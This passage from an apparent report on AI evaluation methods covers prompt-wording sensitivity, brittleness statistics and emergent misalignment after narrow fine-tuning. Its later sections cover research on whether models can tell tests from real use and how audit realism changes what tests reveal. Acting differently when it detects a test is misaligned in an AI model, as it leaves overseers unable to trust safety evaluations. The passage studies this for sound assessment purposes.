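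### Changes in format and wording

Even when two prompts do mean the same thing, a model may handle only one of them correctly. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the format of prompts, such as the capital letters, the spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". They measured the effect by the spread:

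spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy, across equivalent formats

Across 53 tasks with ten prompt formats each, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so changing the format could change which model looked better. *State of What Art?* (2024) found that rewording the instructions could also change which model looked better. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the separator between the worked examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points.

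Some of these swings came from the grading. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as right if the model gave it the highest probability among the valid options. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared that method with having a language model judge whether each answer was correct. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across 12 prompt templates was 28 points with probability-based scoring and 0.5 points with the language model as judge. For maths answers, scores from a carefully written automatic grader were about as steady as those from the language model.

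Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely a product of bad grading. That seems right for average scores, but their human check found more variation in individual answers. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 prompt templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 13 models. Paraphrasing typically changed average accuracy by up to 5 points, yet as many as 47% of questions got conflicting results from different wordings. For example, GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of school maths problems correctly in their original wording and 89.7% on average across all wordings, but its results conflicted on 15% of the problems. On another test, a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, had the same accuracy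 with the original wording as with a majority vote across paraphrases. The two methods disagreed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

Some of the conflicts may come from faulty paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues filtered the paraphrases with two automatic checks, and human reviewers agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample asked the same thing. If 4% of paraphrases are faulty and each question has five, about 18% of questions have at least one faulty paraphrase. But they repeated the analysis with stricter checks and reached the same conclusions.

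### Whether sensitivity has fallen

More recent models still lose accuracy when the prompt changes but the right answer doesn't. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of prompt change on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
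| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typos, missing words and odd spacing within the text | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The best models seem to have become much less sensitive to formatting, but errors within the text remain a problem. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss from three word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures may overstate the problem for people who use it with more reasoning.

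*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also found that sensitivity falls as the models in a series get larger, and that models trained to follow instructions are less sensitive than the versions they started from. But none of these studies tested recent models on the 2023 tasks and formats with the same grading, so it is hard to say how much sensitivity has fallen. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

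### Measuring sensitivity with several wordings

An assessor can measure sensitivity to wording by writing several versions of each test item, checking that they all have the same right answer, and reporting more than the average score. The check matters because automatic paraphrases are sometimes wrong. In *State of What Art?*, human reviewers accepted only 84% of the automatic paraphrases for one benchmark and 90% for another. In the log-file example, replacing "30 days" with "a month" would slightly change which files the assistant should delete.

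The assessor should also run each wording more than once if the model's answers vary at random. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each item correctly, whatever the wording. If the assessor runs ten wordings once each on 100 items, the highest and lowest scores will typically differ by about nine percentage points by chance alone.

The spread between wordings can still hide unstable answers, so Faghih and colleagues also report the share of items that the model gets right under every wording and the share it gets right under at least one. Romanou and colleagues divide the variance in correctness into two parts:

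total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the share of the total variance in a model's results that comes from different wordings of the same item, rather than from differences between items. Suppose two models both get 90% of answers right. One fails every wording of 10% of the items, so all of its variance is between items and its brittleness is 0. The other fails one in ten wordings of every item, so its brittleness is 1. Brittleness was around a half for most of the open models they tested and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so these figures include any random variation in the answers.

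Brittleness also affects how much evidence extra wordings provide about a failure rate. If each item has *k* wordings and the brittleness is *B*, the number of independent tests that the results are worth is roughly:

total tests / (1 + (*k* − 1)(1 − *B*))

With 300 items, ten wordings of each and a brittleness of 0.5, the 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 545 independent ones. If none fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 180, compared with 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 separate prompts drawn from real use. This assumes that serious failures vary with wording as much as ordinary mistakes do, which nobody has shown. Testing several wordings helps show whether a model is sensitive to wording, but an assessor who wants to estimate a failure rate should use most of the tests on different prompts.

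Sadrieh's results suggest that testers can't save effort by finding the worst wording once and using it for everything, because one template is rarely the worst for every example. The interaction between the template and the particular example accounted for 54% of the variability in individual results. A new training method nearly halved that variability in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy, so developers may be able to reduce the problem.

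Wording can also change a safety result completely. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested whether a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, would approve cases or escalate them. With one wording, it escalated almost everything, and its rate of dangerous false approvals was 1.2%. With two others, it approved everything, and the rate was 100%. Its performance was close to guessing throughout, so the low rate came from escalating almost every case, not from recognising danger. Reporting the share of safe cases that the model approved would have revealed this, even with one wording.

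### Emergent misalignment after retraining

Training a neural network on new examples can change weights that the network uses for every prompt, so an assessor who retests only the prompts that resemble the new training data may miss changes in its responses to other prompts. With conventional software, testers can often retest selectively. If an engineer changes the child fare in a ticket machine, a reviewer can trace which other parts of the program use that code and repeat only the tests that run them.

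Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

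A developer who retested only financial questions would miss any damage to the model's other answers. The developer also can't assume that harmless-looking data is safe, because in the experiments on subliminal learning, bad behaviour passed from one model to another through lists of numbers.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage from narrow training is broad but uneven. A model's activations on a prompt before the training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted the activations for the training prompts and the evaluation prompts in similar ways. A developer might be able to use these findings to decide which prompts to retest first. They are weak grounds for skipping the rest, because the activations only partly predict alignment and a tester would have to check that relationship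 again for each new kind of training data.

These experiments used data chosen to cause trouble, so most updates probably do much less harm. A change as large as the one in Llama-3.3-70B is also easy to detect. If 40.7% of answers are misaligned, the chance that ten random answers all look fine is about 0.5%. A small test across many topics is therefore an easy safeguard to run after every update, though it can't rule out a new failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

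### Whether models can tell a test from real use

A test prompt may match real use in wording, meaning and task but differ in a way that the model can detect. If the model behaves differently as a result, the test results will not predict its behaviour in use. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well language models can tell evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The team scored the answers by AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

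Li and colleagues updated the experiment with 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 real ones. For each of 12 models, they chose up to five questions that best brought out its ability to tell the two apart, such as whether the interaction seemed to serve a real task. The model's score for a transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to an evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company had the highest AUROC.

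These scores don't show how often a model detects a test when it isn't prompted to look for one. The real transcripts also came from public sources, so they may differ from a developer's own traffic. All the models, whichever company had made them, judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use. Replacing the last few replies in a real conversation with new ones did not remove this effect. The effect is relevant to OpenAI's method of simulating deployment, which also has a new model continue conversations that an older one began.

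Models may also be recognising a test's format rather than its purpose. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well 37 open models recognised tests. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, below the human score of 0.819 that the paper cites. On prompts whose format didn't reveal the answer, the best score fell to 0.622 and several models dropped to about chance. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models recognise tests better, but Nayan and colleagues found that size mattered only slightly and that training to follow instructions mattered more.

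If a model recognises a test's format and this changes the results, that alone is a problem for an assessor. Nayan and colleagues found that 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%. But telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%, so the models were not simply behaving better when they thought they were being tested.

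Reading a model's answers is a poor way to find out whether it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the activations of six open models to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested. The difference in activations may partly reflect format, since the test prompts came from benchmarks and the real ones from ordinary chats.

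A scenario can also seem realistic to its writers but be easy for a model to recognize as a test. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied audits in which one language model invents a situation and plays the user and the computer system, while the model under test responds. They showed the tested model an audit transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit about half the time.

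| Model under test | Chose the standard audit | Chose the improved audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

To improve the audits, the team had the auditing model draft each step several times, revise the drafts after feedback on their realism, and use the best one. The improved audits drew out more worrying behaviour from three of the models and less from GPT-5.5. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests in routine work. Realism therefore affects what a test finds, although the improved audits also drifted further from the scenarios the team had planned.

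An assessor can calculate how much this could matter. Let *p* be the failure rate in real use and *r* the share of tests that the model recognises. If it never fails on a test it recognises, the failure rate in testing is:

(1 − *r*) × *p*

If *r* is 80%, the tests show only a fifth of the real failure rate, so 2,995 clean tests support a limit of 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean results supports any limit. These figures are the worst case and apply only to failures that depend on whether the model recognises a test. A coding assistant that misreads a date will probably make the same mistake in tests and in real use. A model might also behave worse in a test because it infers that its actions have no real consequences, and the test would then overstate the risk.

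### When results carry over to new prompts and models

Models often generalise well. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether rewording changed four models' choices about which of two subjects to attend to first, for instance a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. It found no statistically reliable change in any of the models across 262 prompts, each paraphrased and run four times. The paper adds that this does not show every rewording would be harmless.

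Results from older models can also help predict the abilities of new ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied benchmarks that have become too easy for scores to separate the best models. It had language models compare transcripts of correct answers from new models with those from older models of known ability. These comparisons helped predict the abilities of 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 in four areas. Other ways of using the same transcripts were less reliable.

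This kind of evidence can support an average score when the new prompts set the same kind of task, come from similar users and are graded the same way. If accuracy is 90%, an error of one percentage point rarely changes a decision. But one percentage point is 100 times a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10,000, so a shift too small to notice in the average could exceed the limit many times over. Even if none of the 262 paraphrases had changed a model's choice, that would only show that fewer than about 1 in 88 such paraphrases do. If ten paraphrases of a single prompt produce no failures, 26% of its wordings could still fail.

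Predicting rare failures requires evidence about the prompts most likely to cause them. Jones and colleagues' forecasts use such evidence, but they would underestimate failures if the model behaved better on the test queries than on similar queries from real users.
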